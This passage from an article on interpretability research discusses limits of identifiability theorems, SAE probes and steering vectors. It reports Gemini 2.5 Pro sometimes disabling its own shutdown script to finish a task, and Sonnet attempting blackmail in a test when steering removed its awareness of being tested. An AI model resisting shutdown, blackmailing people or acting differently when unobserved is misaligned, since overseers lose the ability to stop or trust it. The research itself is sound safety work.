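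Joshi and colleagues cite the poor performance of SAE probes on new data as a failure that the theory makes predictable. But Google DeepMind found the problem by testing the probes, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting such failures is still future work.

The Sonnet experiment shows why interpreting a steering vector correctly can matter for safety. According to Google DeepMind, several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning the test but didn't make it more likely to attempt blackmail in the test scenario. Stopping these mentions is therefore not enough to identify the right vector. The researchers also can't choose whichever vector produces the most misbehaviour, because that would bias their measurement. The 8% estimates how the model would behave outside a test if the chosen vector only removed its suspicion, but is partly a side effect if the vector also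 made the model more hostile.

Claims about behaviour alone may need much less evidence. In another experiment, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This supports the claim that the new wording works in that setting, whatever happened inside the model. It gives weaker evidence that confusion was the cause, since a model with a mild preference for finishing its task might also obey a firmer instruction.

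Neither approach gives much assurance about future models. Google DeepMind says researchers can rarely study their final goal directly, because it usually concerns models that don't exist yet. An identifiability theorem would apply to those models only if they met its conditions, and nobody can check today whether they will.

### Guarantees under ideal conditions

The usual theorems compare models that fit an infinite amount of data perfectly. Joshi and colleagues see an advantage in guarantees that don't depend on model size, the amount of data or computing power. But for the same reason, researchers can't use them to judge whether 50,000 examples are enough, or whether training stopped close enough to the best solution. Buchholz and colleagues, for instance, got a mean correlation of only 0.05 in one test on variables that were identifiable in theory.

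Even a nearly perfect fit may not be enough for identifiability, since language models with almost equal predictions can have very different representations. Some theorems allow for errors, but their limits can be too strict to meet in practice. Nelson and colleagues' theorem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) required errors below 0.7%, while their trained SAEs had errors of roughly 40%.

The assumptions are also hard to check. Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to verify that their data vary in the required way and not to rely on a low training loss. For the sparse shift autoencoder, this means checking that any two varying concepts sometimes change separately. But researchers use the method because they don't have a list of the concepts. They could label a few important ones, such as sentiment and topic, and check those, but an unlabelled concept, such as review length, might still always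 change with one of them.

Artificial data avoid this problem because the researcher knows the true variables, but scoring the result can still be hard. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues constructed representations by hand so that imperfect training couldn't affect the scores. Every common measure of recovery was misleading in at least one setting, and even unlimited data wouldn't fix the problems caused by a measure's own assumptions.

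One of their examples is an electrical circuit with four variables: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The resistance depends on the temperature, and the voltage is the current times the resistance:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms, α is 0.004 per degree and T₀ is 20 degrees. At 45 degrees and 2 amperes, the resistance must be 110 ohms and the voltage 220 volts. A representation that contains only temperature and current therefore loses no information, although it omits two of the four variables. The existing measures can't distinguish this representation from one that omits variables carrying information of their own.

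Joshi, Saulus and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone. This supports part of the pragmatic view, because a researcher has to decide which variables are worth recovering before asking whether a method has recovered them.

Joshi and colleagues also ask whether researchers could use causal theory to predict, before editing a fact in a model, which prompts the edit should carry over to. This could give the theory a practical test, since researchers could then try the edit on those prompts and compare the predictions with simpler guesses.
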